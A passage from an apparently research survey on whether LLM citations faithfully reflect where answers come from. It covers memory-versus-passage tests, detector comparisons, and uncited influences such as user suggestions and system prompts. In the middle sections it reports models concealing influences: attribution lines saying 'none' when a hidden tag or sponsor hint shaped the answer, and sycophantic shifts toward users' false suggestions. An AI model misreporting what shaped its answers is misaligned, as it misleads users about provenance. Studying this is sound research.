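They discovered this flaw when people who couldn't see the automatic labels disagreed with 18 of the 97 labels, 15 times because of this flaw. Depending on the condition, 31% to 95% of the claims first labelled as memory still had the true value visible in a title or the question. Correcting the flaw lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other studies that swap names or dates in passages could have the same problem.

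For the corrected test, three graduate students each judged 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B. Their majority verdict matched the automatic label in 83% of cases. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the test attributed the answer to the passages, but the students thought it came from memory. In 15 of those, the model repeated the altered value but objected to it.

In 140 cases (25.7% of its records), Qwen2.5-14B reported the altered value, gave the value it remembered and said that the source looked wrong. For example, when the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it repeated the date with two citations and warned of a possible error in the information provided. Llama-3.1-8B did this five times, Qwen2.5-7B once and the smaller models never. Qwen2.5-14B objected in 43 cases even though the change was only 2 to 5 years.

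Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Neither "passage" nor "memory" is quite the right label, because the answer contains one value from each source. If larger models detect edits more often, the test will increasingly measure how they respond to a suspicious document. The largest model in the study has 14 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether that happens.

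### Why entailment checks missed the memory claims

Value substitution needs a second answer for every claim, so Abbas and colleagues also looked for a way to detect answers from memory with less computation. They scored each detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen memory claim a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen passage claim, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5.

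Entailment checks averaged 0.51. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models that answer from memory and pick a citation that agrees with what they have written. The cited passage then supports the sentence just as well as if the model had copied from it.

This argument is sound for ordinary passages, but it doesn't fully explain the experiment, which used edited passages. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 memory claims cited a passage containing the value it stated, whereas 96.5% of its cited passage claims did. A good entailment model should have detected this difference easily, but the average support score was higher for the memory claims (0.33) than for the passage claims (0.21). Abbas and colleagues repeated the check with three more entailment models, and the average AUROC across all four was 0.53.

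These checkers failed at the simpler task of noticing that a passage gave a different number. A stronger checker, such as an LLM judge, would probably notice and get a much higher AUROC, but only by detecting the tester's edit, which real passages don't contain. The argument is therefore a better reason than the measurements to expect support checks to miss answers from memory.

### What ten detection methods measure

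Abbas and colleagues compared the entailment check with nine other methods on the same claims. The table groups the ten methods by what they measure and gives the average AUROC over the six models.

| What the method measures | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| How the passages change the model's distribution at the disputed value | Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.79 |
| | Change in entropy | 0.79 |
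| How the passages change the probability of the whole sentence | ConSens | 0.70 |
| | Sentence likelihood | 0.67 |
| How the claim's probability depends on particular passages | Sufficiency | 0.67 |
| | Leave-one-out, sum over passages | 0.62 |
| | Leave-one-out, largest effect | 0.61 |
| | Necessity | 0.59 |
| Whether the passages support the claim | Entailment | 0.51 |
| Whether the model's likelihoods favour memory or the passages | TrustMargin | 0.46 |

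Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are. If they are spread over several years without the passages and concentrated on one year with them, the entropy at "1932" drops sharply, which suggests that the answer depended on the passages. If the probabilities were already concentrated without the passages, the entropy changes little.

Looking at the exact token helps because most of a sentence is irrelevant to the disputed fact. In "The bridge opened to traffic in March 1932", only the last token carries the year, so averaging over the sentence dilutes its signal.

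Deleting passages does worse because removing A makes every possible year less well supported, without creating a conflict between the model's memory and the passages. Extra computation doesn't solve this. When Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B with 64 random deletions per claim, it scored 0.51, though it was never meant to detect memory. For most of the other methods, Abbas and colleagues recomputed the underlying quantity instead of running the published software. They also left out methods that read the model's internal states.

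A probability measured only with the passages present was useless for five of the six models. With A in the prompt, the model assigns a high probability to 1932 whether the year comes from memory or from A. All the useful information came from the model's predictions without the passages.

That is also the main weakness of the best detectors. They measure what the model already knew, but a model can know a fact and still take it from a passage. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims. By the substitution test, only 29 of these (13%) were memory claims, and the other 191 followed the edited passages. Of the 205 claims whose value it couldn't produce, 6 (3%) were memory claims. Knowing a fact thus makes an answer from memory more likely, but far from certain. For the 220 known claims, where a detector is most needed, the entropy method's AUROC fell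 from 0.78 to 0.65.

A working detector would also have to find the suspicious value by itself. Each answer had about four candidate numbers, and when the detector had to scan all of them, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

### From a score to a warning

Because memory claims are rare, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.79 gives mostly false warnings. Suppose a company checks 1,000 claims from Qwen2.5-7B, of which 82 come from memory (the 8.2% in the table). Its detector catches 70% of these and wrongly flags 25% of the others, which is typical for an AUROC of about 0.8.

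- It flags 57 of the 82 memory claims.
- It also flags 230 of the 918 passage claims.
- Of its 287 flags, 57 are right, which is about one in five.

If the true rate is 4.6%, as the smallest date changes suggest, about one in eight of the detector's flags is correct. At the 8.2% rate, the detector would have to lower its false alarm rate from 25% to about 6%, while still catching 70% of the memory claims, for half its flags to be correct.

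Abbas and colleagues tested this kind of flagging on their own data. They measured provenance honesty, the share of claims whose origin a system presents truthfully. With Qwen2.5-7B, a system that cites every claim and flags none scores 91.8%, because 8.2% of the claims come from memory. Flagging a claim from memory raises the score and flagging one from a passage lowers it, so flagging helps only if more than half the flags are right. The highest share of correct flags was 45%, with Qwen2.5-14B, so flagging didn't improve provenance honesty for any of the six models, no matter how many claims the detector flagged.

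This calculation treats both mistakes as equally bad. If missing a memory claim is c times as bad as a false flag, flagging is worthwhile when

share of flags that are right > 1 / (1 + c)

A detector that is right one time in five is thus worth using if c is above 4. A value that high is defensible, because a missed memory claim gives the reader a false account of where the answer came from, while a false flag only makes them check a good citation. At c = 5, the best policy reduced the weighted total of mistakes by 46% for Qwen2.5-14B, but it flagged 35% of the claims. Readers who see a warning on every third claim may well stop paying attention to the warnings.

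Another approach changes what a model can cite. In *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train models to cite either an extract from a document or a statement of their own knowledge with a confidence score. In their example, a model is asked for the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. It cites a document for the claim that the treaty was signed in Maastricht, in the Netherlands, and its own memory, with a confidence of 0.8, for the claim that Amsterdam is the capital.

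Shen and colleagues measure whether answers are right, whether references support them, how convincing and concise the references are, and whether the confidence scores match how often the remembered statements are true. These measures leave open whether claims with a document citation came from the document and whether claims marked as memory came from memory. Value substitution could test at least the document citations.

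### What a conflict shows about an agreement

Value substitution tests the model when its memory and the passages conflict, but the original answer was given when they agreed, so the test can misidentify the source of that answer in either direction. The model might have read 1932 in passage A, then rejected 1936 in the second run because that year conflicted with its memory. The test would then attribute the claim to memory, even though the original citation was faithful. It is also possible that the model first answered 1932 from memory and accepted 1936 only because every passage gave it, in which case the test would wrongly attribute the original answer to the passages.

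Three quantities show how much this matters. Let m be the share of the original answers that came from memory, s the share of those that switch to the edited value, and r the share of the passage answers that go back to the remembered value. Then

measured rate = m × (1 − s) + (1 − m) × r

The test measures only the left-hand side. Suppose Qwen2.5-7B originally answered from memory whenever it could, so all 220 known claims came from memory and the other 205 came from the passages. Then m is 0.52, s is 0.87 and r is 0.03, which gives 0.082. If the model instead never answered from memory but went back to the remembered value in 8.2% of the edited runs, m is 0 and r is 0.082, which gives the same result. The measured 8.2% is therefore compatible with a true rate of answering from memory anywhere from zero to about half.

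Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that a model might use a passage and still resist the edit. They add that their annotators' disagreements with the test were mostly in the opposite direction, so the test may undercount answers from memory. But the annotators judged the edited run, and they couldn't see where the original answer came from either.

### Which source models prefer

A tester could correct the measured rate if s and r were stable for a given model, but studies of conflicts between memory and context suggest that they aren't.

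In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false sentence before each of 450 questions, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the false sentence 98% to 99% of the time, although they had answered 46% to 62% of the questions correctly without it. Value substitution would label nearly all such answers as coming from the passages, including answers the model could reliably give from memory, so a low memory rate for such a model mostly reflects its tendency to follow the text it is given.

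The same models behaved differently when the conversation changed. When they had already given their own answer in an earlier turn, Claude followed the false sentence 85% of the time and GPT-5.5 84%, though Gemini still did so 96% of the time. For 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata also told the models that the document might contain errors and that they should use their own knowledge. The three models then followed the false sentence only 6% to 12% of the time.

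The wording of the question alone can have an even larger effect. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". With this wording, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead, it did so 95% of the time. These were text-completion prompts without a chat format, so the exact figures may not carry over to an assistant. Even so, the results make it hard to describe a model's preference between memory and context without specifying the prompt.

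Larger models tended to rely more on memory in this study, as in Abbas and colleagues' Qwen results. The rank correlation between size and use of memory was 0.53, though it varied by family. Part of the reason is that small models have memorized fewer facts. On questions about who wrote a book, several of the smallest models recalled no answers even without a conflict, so they had no remembered answer to prefer. Further training had no consistent effect. It lowered the use of memory by 13 percentage points on average in Qwen3 and raised it by 21 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

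Larger models don't always resist false input more than smaller ones do. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine open models turn lists of facts into sentences. The outputs reproduced false facts almost as accurately as true ones, with a difference of only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the gap was no bigger for large models than for small ones. A less reliable LLM judge put the overall difference at 0.18, so a poor judge can exaggerate a model's resistance to false input. There were exceptions, such as when Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain and wrote the true year, 1620. Rewriting a list of facts probably also draws less on a model's memory than answering a question does.

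False information also has more influence when it is believable, which fits the effect of moving the date further. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer multiple-choice questions from its own knowledge and ignore an accompanying passage. It was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with its knowledge, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. When told to use only the passage, it was about 31 points less accurate with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with its memory. So instructions don't fully control which source even a strong commercial model uses.

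The way the tester writes the false passage also affects the result. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), Jeripity Venkata uses this to explain two older results that seem to contradict each other. Models kept their remembered answer about 47% of the time when researchers swapped a name in an existing passage, but followed a fluent, newly written false passage about 96% of the time. A swapped name can leave clues that the passage has changed. Value substitution has the same weakness, since a passage that now dates the bridge's opening to 1957 may still mention the Great Depression, and a model could reject the date by reading the passage carefully.

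### Looking for traces inside the model

Some researchers try to avoid the conflict by looking for signs of the source in the model's internal states. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared these states with and without a passage in the prompt. From the difference, they could tell fairly well whether the passage was of the kind the model had seen in training, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models. They state that this doesn't show which source the model used for a particular answer. A model that saw a passage in training could answer from memory, but it may still have used the passage in the prompt.

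Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that conflict tests confuse where an answer came from with how the model resolved a conflict between sources. They therefore trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input, on cases with only one possible source. They removed names from the passage if the model could recall them and left them in if it couldn't. On new examples, the probe identified whether an answer came from memory or the passage with a score of up to 0.96 out of 1.

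Brink and colleagues then applied the probe to questions that the model could answer from either the passage or memory. The probe classified 87.1% of these answers as coming from the passage. In Abbas and colleagues' test, 87% of the claims that Qwen2.5-7B already knew followed the edited passages. The similar results suggest that models mostly use the passage even when they know the answer, but the two studies use different questions. Brink and colleagues' probe also can't be checked on answers that could come from either source, because nobody knows which source the model used. In the probe's training data, an answer came from the passage exactly when the passage contained the name, so the probe may partly detect whether the passage contains the answer. Its score fell to 0.72 when Brink and colleagues put the right answer into an unrelated passage.

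The most detailed experiment of this kind is also limited by the difference between having a source available and using it. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a document and a question, such as what the capital of France is, and then asked whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. When the document stated "The capital of France is Paris", the models attributed "Paris" to the document. When the document was irrelevant, they gave the same answer but attributed it to their own knowledge.

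To find out what these reports were based on, the researchers edited the models' stored calculations after the answer but before the question about its source. Replacing the stored document with another one never changed the report, even though the models could quote the new document. The researchers then copied in the calculations stored for the question and answer from a run with a different document, keeping the wording identical. The report switched in every eligible case. The models' reports therefore depended on a trace left while they were answering, not on rereading the document.

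That is better evidence of a link to the answering process than any citation marker in the studies so far. But the trace could mean that the model took "Paris" from the document, or only that a document with the right answer was there when it answered. Afendulev and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with a further comparison that kept the document the same, but the result left both open.

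## Influences on the answer that are not cited

The tests so far start from a citation and look for evidence that the cited passage produced the claim. A tester can also start from whatever influenced the answer and check whether it is cited. Citations are complete if they include everything that influenced the answer, and any influence they omit is called an uncited influence.

Suppose someone asks the bridge assistant when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened and adds, "I think it was 1930." The model would have answered 1932 without that remark, but it now answers 1930 and cites passage C, which gives that year and so supports the claim. The citation may even be faithful, since the model could have taken the year from the passage. But the citation doesn't show that the user's guess changed the answer, so the user may well take the reply as independent confirmation.

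No list of sources can include everything that influenced an answer, because every answer also depends on the model's training and the wording of the question. A tester therefore has to choose which possible influences to check. Counting omissions isn't enough to judge the citations, because an assistant that always cites every passage omits none but doesn't help the reader find out which ones mattered.

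### What can change an answer without a citation

The table lists the main candidates. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation.

| Influence | Bridge example | Can a citation name it? | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other retrieved passages | B gives the same year as A | Yes | Delete the passage and ask again |
| The user's suggestion | "I think it was 1930" | Usually not | Delete the remark and ask again |
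| The system prompt | An instruction to prefer one publisher | Usually not | Edit the prompt, which only the developer can normally do |
| Tool outputs | A calculator returns the bridge's age | Sometimes | Change the output and replay the rest of the run |
| Search queries and ranking | A page with another year ranks too low to reach the model | No | Search again with other queries or another order |
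| Training | The model has memorised 1932 | Rarely | Retrain the model, or use indirect tests such as value substitution |

Search removes most of the web before the model writes anything, and the model then cites only some of the pages it receives. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the data that ChatGPT's website transmits while it answers. Depending on the model, ChatGPT retrieved an average of 19 to 74 pages per answer and cited 6 to 8. In the transcripts that Selvam and Ghosh collected, GPT-5.4 received a median of 12 documents per question and cited 6. These counts don't show how many of the uncited pages affected the answer, and some probably had no effect.

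ChatGPT also rewrote almost every question before searching. When the question was in Chinese, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant searched only in English in about two-thirds of runs. When Jiang and colleagues asked each question 20 times, more than 40% of the pages these two models retrieved appeared in only one run. The evidence available to the model can therefore depend on a query the reader never sees. Chen and Koudas note that an experiment with a fixed set of sources omits this stage, although most of the variation in citations arises there.

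A system prompt can change a recommendation without adding any evidence for it. In *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), the system prompt included a hint that one airline was a sponsor. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight, which cost about twice as much, 46.9% of the time on average, and two OpenAI models did so 53.0% of the time. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, the rates fell to 1.0% and 0%. An assistant could support such a recommendation with accurate links to the flight's price and timetable, but those links would not reveal the sponsorship.

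System prompts are largely opaque to users (*Who Controls the Conversation?*, 2026). According to *Prompt Governance?* (2026), most providers keep them confidential, and many tell their models not to reveal them. Some companies publish theirs, and some jurisdictions have begun to require or encourage disclosure in specific contexts. But providers can change a prompt quickly, so a published version may not be the one behind a particular answer.

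The influence of the user's own words is easier to test, because a tester can leave them out. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao this way, and all three models sometimes agreed with a false belief the user had stated. With reasoning turned on, 56.1% of Qwen's initially uncertain answers and 39.8% of Doubao's changed to the wrong answer the user had suggested.

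### Ten passages and two citations

Faizan and Alharthi's system, ProvenAI, gives each retrieved passage one of four labels, depending on whether the answer cites the passage and whether the passage influenced the answer. It estimates influence by deleting the passage and scoring how much the answer changes, but these scores mostly reflect changes in wording.

| | Score at or above the cut-off | Score below the cut-off |
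|---|---|---|
| **Cited** | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| **Not cited** | Uncited influential | Low influence |

"Used" here means only that deleting the passage changed the output enough. The four labels are a sensible way to organise an audit, but only one worked case supports them, because the full run did not measure influence.

In one case, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters received ten passages and had to say whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly answered that both were American and cited the two articles that the dataset marks as evidence. ProvenAI labelled one of these citations "used" and the other "hallucinated". Of the eight uncited passages, it labelled seven "influential" and one "low influence". Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American filmmakers may have made "American" a more stable answer.

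The scoring rules exaggerate this result. The cut-off is the median score or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher. When the median is the cut-off, at least five of the ten passages reach it, but the configuration allowed only two citations. At least three passages then count as uncited influences, whichever ones the model cites. The average score was 0.97 out of a possible 1, so even the lowest-scoring passage must have scored about 0.65 or more. Deleting the passage behind the "hallucinated" citation therefore changed most of the answer's words too. The small model probably rewrote its answer after almost any deletion, and a measure based on words can't distinguish a change in reasoning from a change in wording.

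### Do models report what influenced them?

A model could make up for missing citations by stating what its answer depended on, which is called self-attribution. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested how accurate such statements are. For a user who suggests 1930 in the bridge example, the test would work like this:

1. Ask the question with the suggestion, and instruct the model to end with a line naming any supplied information its answer depends on, or "none".
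2. Ask the question four more times without the suggestion.
3. Label the suggestion influential if the model answered 1930 with it and at most once in the four runs without it.
4. Label it non-influential if the model did not answer 1930 with it, or answered 1930 at least three times without it.
5. Discard the case if the model answered 1930 with the suggestion and exactly twice without it.

The model makes an omission error if it doesn't name an influential suggestion, and a false attribution error if it names a non-influential one. Zhou and colleagues combine the two into

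balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential cases attributed + share of non-influential cases not attributed)

A model scores 0.5 if it always names the suggestion, never names it, or guesses at random, so an assistant cannot do better than chance by citing everything.

Zhou and colleagues ran the test on eleven frontier models in October 2026, with 1,708 questions from a trivia set and a set of common misconceptions. They asked each question twice, once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. The table shows seven of the models.

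| Model | Attributed when influential | Attributed when non-influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 16% | 3% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven models named a suggestion that had influenced their answer in at most 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 did so more often, but they also named suggestions that had not influenced their answers. When models named nothing in the last line of an influenced answer, they disclosed the influence elsewhere in the response in at most 3% of the cases checked.

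The suggestions seldom influenced the models' answers, so only a small share of answers could omit such an influence. Wrong suggestions influenced answers to 0.6% to 5.9% of trivia questions and 3.1% to 11.8% of questions about misconceptions. Claude Opus 5.5 had 126 influenced cases, counting both correct and wrong suggestions.

The removal test measures whether an answer depends on a suggestion, so it could wrongly count an attribution as false when the model used a suggestion it didn't need. This could account for some of the attributions counted as false, but not GPT-5 mini's. When that model rejected a wrong suggestion and gave a different answer, it still attributed its answer to the suggestion about 65% of the time.

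The frontier models' scores for suggestions also don't measure how well they cite retrieved passages. Zhou and colleagues tested that only on smaller open models. Developers train models to cite passages but may not train them to credit a user's guess. Even within one model, results can differ greatly between kinds of information. Gemini 3.1 Pro named an influential user suggestion in 8% of cases, but named an influential answer key in the system prompt in 92% of 40 cases. GPT-5 never named the answer key, though the key influenced its answer in only eight cases.

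### Training models to name their influences

Zhou and colleagues' training method, CREDIT, uses the removal test to write better attribution lines:

1. The model answers questions that come with a suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool output or another AI's answer, and ends with an attribution line.
2. The removal test labels each piece of information as influential or non-influential for that model.
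3. Software replaces only the last line. For an influential piece, the new line names it and states that the model would not have given the answer without it. For a non-influential piece, the new line is "none".
4. The model trains on the corrected responses, with its reasoning and answers otherwise unchanged.

Nobody has to label anything, and the removal runs happen only during training. The table gives the results for user suggestions on 105 test questions.

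| Model | Balanced accuracy | Influential suggestions omitted | Non-influential suggestions attributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

On the 1,708 questions that the frontier models answered, Qwen3-8B rose from 0.53 to 0.79, higher than all eleven of them. However, the frontier models had only an instruction and no training for this task.

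Much of the gain for wrong suggestions could come from a simple rule of crediting the suggestion whenever the answer matches it. This rule scores 0.94 to 0.99 when the suggestion is wrong, because a model seldom gives a particular wrong answer unless someone suggests it. When the suggestion is correct, the rule scores only 0.53 to 0.58 for the two Qwen models, because they often give the correct answer without it. A better test of CREDIT therefore uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, where the rule can score no more than 0.5. On these, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.80, depending on the question set, so the model had evidently learned to do more than check for a match.

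Instructions were much less effective. Zhou and colleagues told the untrained models to name only information that changed their answer. Qwen3-8B still named only about one influential suggestion in five. Qwen3-14B named most of them, but also named 44% to 46% of the suggestions that made no difference.

Training a model to mention the influence in its reasoning didn't carry over to the answer either. Qwen3-8B scored 0.74 in its reasoning, which the user doesn't see, while its final line stayed at 0.50. Even after CREDIT training, the reasoning and the final line can disagree. When asked which leader Ramón Mercader assassinated, Qwen3-8B followed a hidden tag that gave "Fidel Castro" instead of Leon Trotsky. The model named the tag as the source in its reasoning, but its final line was "none". Among responses that drafted an attribution line in the reasoning, 26% had a final line that contradicted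 the draft.

For retrieved passages, the untrained model's main error was crediting passages that had not influenced its answer. Zhou and colleagues used 200 science questions with passages that argue for a wrong answer. Untrained Qwen3-8B attributed its answer to the passage in 98% of cases where the passage had influenced it and 65% of cases where it had not. This fits Abbas and colleagues' finding that models cite passages for claims they made from memory. CREDIT lowered the rate of false attributions to between 21% and 38% over three training runs, and the model still named 86% to 92% of the influential passages. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84.

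Each of these prompts contained one passage, but a search assistant may receive dozens. When Zhou and colleagues combined two pieces of information that pointed to different answers, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.64 to 0.75. But when the influential piece was another AI's answer, the trained Qwen models named it only 8% to 9% of the time.

CREDIT hardly helped with system prompts. On notes that gave an answer key, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.62 to 0.63, and the trained model omitted 72% of the influential notes. When a note simply stated a wrong answer, the trained model answered correctly only 1% of the time, yet it named the note in just 2% of influential cases. Adding system prompts to the list of things the model should report made little difference.

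CREDIT's training data contained no system-prompt notes, so including them might fix the problem. The method seems to need broad training data. After training on user suggestions alone, Qwen3-8B got worse at crediting tool outputs, with balanced accuracy falling from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to credit either the user or nothing. Some models may also be disposed not to mention system prompts, and Zhou and colleagues' tests can't distinguish this explanation from the lack of training examples.

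CREDIT training left the influence itself almost unchanged. Wrong suggestions turned 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers wrong before training and 18% afterwards. The model's attribution lines are predictions of what a removal test would find, and about one in six was wrong (339 of 2,121 across several kinds of information). Zhou and colleagues recommend rerunning the model as a check in high-stakes settings. That requires four extra answers for one piece of information and eight for two. The tester must also be able to remove a piece without changing the task, which is easy for a user's suggestion but hard for a system prompt or a tool output in the middle of a long run.

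### Passages that steer a search

In a search agent, a passage can also influence the answer by affecting what the agent looks for next. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes an agent that had to find the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. Its first search returned a passage that named Linda Lingle as the sixth governor but didn't mention a party. The agent put her name into its next query, which returned a passage with the answer.

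If the agent then writes only "Republican" and cites the second passage, the citation omits the first passage, which led the agent to the second. Whether this is a mistake depends on the claim. The second passage alone supports "Linda Lingle was a Republican", but both are needed to support "the sixth governor of Hawaii was a Republican".

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues measured how often this happens by running an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They deleted each passage the agent had read, one at a time, and replayed the run from that point. They counted a passage as helpful if deleting it led, on balance, to a worse answer, a less productive next query or more turns. They also gave each passage, without the search history, to a separate reader and checked whether it improved the reader's answer.

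Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use "bridge evidence" to mean passages that helped the agent but not the separate reader. These made up 35.7% of the 23,322 observations. A passage's usefulness when read alone had almost no correlation with its usefulness in the agent's search (−0.026).

The 35.7% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues largely acknowledge. Single passages helped the separate reader only 3.3% of the time, and 36.9% of passages helped the agent. If helping the reader and helping the agent were unrelated, about 35.7% of passages (96.7% × 36.9%) would fall into the bridge category by chance. The median passage had no measured effect on the run. On average, deleting a passage made the final answer very slightly better, so many of the effects may come from an unstable agent that takes a different route after any change.

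The count also doesn't measure whether a bridge passage supplied a name for the next query, as the Lingle passage did. In a separate analysis, names that distinguished relevant passages from irrelevant ones appeared in the next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant passages. This is good evidence that agents carry useful names forward. But agents were no more likely to carry such names forward from bridge passages (5.1%) than from passages that also helped the separate reader (6.2%), so the proposed mechanism remains unproven for bridge passages as a group.

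Some passages in the bridge category may only have saved the agent a turn without changing its answer, in which case they would not count as uncited influences on the answer. The study covers one 7-billion-parameter agent and did not examine which passages its answers cited. It shows that passages with no direct answer can matter, but does not measure how often citations omit them.

### Errors that pass between agents

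In deep research systems, the agent that writes the report may never see the pages it cites. In Nvidia's AI-Q, for example, researcher agents search the web and write notes, and a main agent turns the notes into a report. The notes can shape every sentence, but the report links only to web pages.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, trace faulty citations back through such systems. They compare a sentence with the input of the agent that wrote it and sort any error into one of four types:

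- **Hallucination:** the input does not fully support the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the input supports the sentence only with the help of text that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the supporting text had citations, but the agent left them all out.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent gave some citations, but not all those that the sentence needs.

If the sentence passes, they move to the agent that wrote the supporting text and repeat the comparison there. They applied this method to 20 research questions. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports arose at the main agent and 14.8% at the researcher agents. About 70% of the main agent's errors were missing or incomplete citations, and the rest were hallucinations. In a second system, MS-Agent, the main agent accounted for 52.6% of the errors. In a third, TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, it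 accounted for all the errors, 95% of which were hallucinations.

The search probably raises the share of errors attributed to the main agent because it starts from the final report and stops at the first agent that fails. If a researcher agent invents a claim and the main agent then drops the claim's citation, the search attributes the error only to the main agent. When Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from each agent separately, 70.8% of the AI-Q researcher agents' sentences contained an error, compared with 30.9% of the main agent's.

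Hirsch and colleagues test whether the input entails a sentence. They don't delete any of the input to find out whether the sentence depended on it. In one report, AI-Q's main agent described a Japanese study of food safety and included details that were missing from its notes. Some of those details appear on the cited page, so Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the model already had information about the subject. If a researcher's note had contained the same details, the sentence would have passed the test, even if the main agent had still written it from memory.

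The tracing is still useful for finding errors that a check of the final step would miss. In another AI-Q report, a search tool's summary contained an invented claim that the US Space Force planned to share its tracking data with civilian users. A researcher repeated the claim in a note and attached the web addresses supplied with the summary. The main agent summarised the note accurately, so its step contained no error, but the reader received a false claim with links to real articles that don't contain it. The citations don't include the summary that caused the error.

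An LLM judge makes each of these comparisons. Its labels matched human annotators' labels 76% of the time on 50 sentences from AI-Q, so the split between error types is approximate.

Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. In one, they told the main agent not to use information without citations. In the other, they replaced the researchers' notes with excerpts from the pages the notes cited. Each change raised the share of claims that the citations supported from 64.5% to about 70%, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the standard errors were 3 to 4 points. Replacing the notes removes them as an influence, while the instruction leaves the uncited text in the main agent's input, where it can still affect the report.

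## Whether an accurate citation explains an answer

Even if every citation were faithful and nothing that influenced an answer went uncited, whether the citations explained the answer would still depend on what counts as an explanation. Philosophers and psychologists were arguing about that long before language models existed.

### The argument and its premises

The argument for accepting such citations as explanations has three steps:

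1. An explanation of an answer states what the answer rested on.
2. Faithful and complete citations name what the answer rested on.
3. So faithful and complete citations explain the answer.

Wallat and colleagues hold something like the first premise. They classify a citation that a model writes along with its answer as a self-explanation, and they quote a dictionary that defines "attribute" as explaining something by indicating a cause.

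Saying that an answer "rested on" a passage can mean either that the passage justifies the answer or that it caused the model to give it. "Explanation" has the same ambiguity. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) defines it as "a justification or reason for a belief or action". In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues use it for the details that show why an answer is correct, and they note that these details need not show why the model gave that answer.

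If "rested on" means justification, the argument works, but it doesn't need faithful citations. The cited page only has to support the answer, so a page that a search step found after the model had finished answering would explain the answer just as well. If "rested on" means causation, faithfulness matters, but both premises then have problems.

The second premise fails when the model's input includes evidence against its answer. Suppose the bridge assistant writes "probably 1932" and would have left out "probably" if passage C had not given 1930. C changed the answer, so a complete set of citations must include it. But C doesn't support 1932, so citing it for that claim can't be faithful. No set of markers on that sentence can be both faithful and complete. The assistant could add "One source gives 1930" and cite C for that, but then the reader would learn about the conflicting evidence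 from the added sentence rather than from the markers on the original one.

### Why 1932 and not 1930

The first premise faces a more general objection. In his survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller reports that people explain why an event happened rather than something else, even when they leave the alternative unstated. Philosophers call the event the fact and the alternative the foil. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty", which is a good explanation if the foil is drinking nothing but a bad one if the foil is drinking tea.

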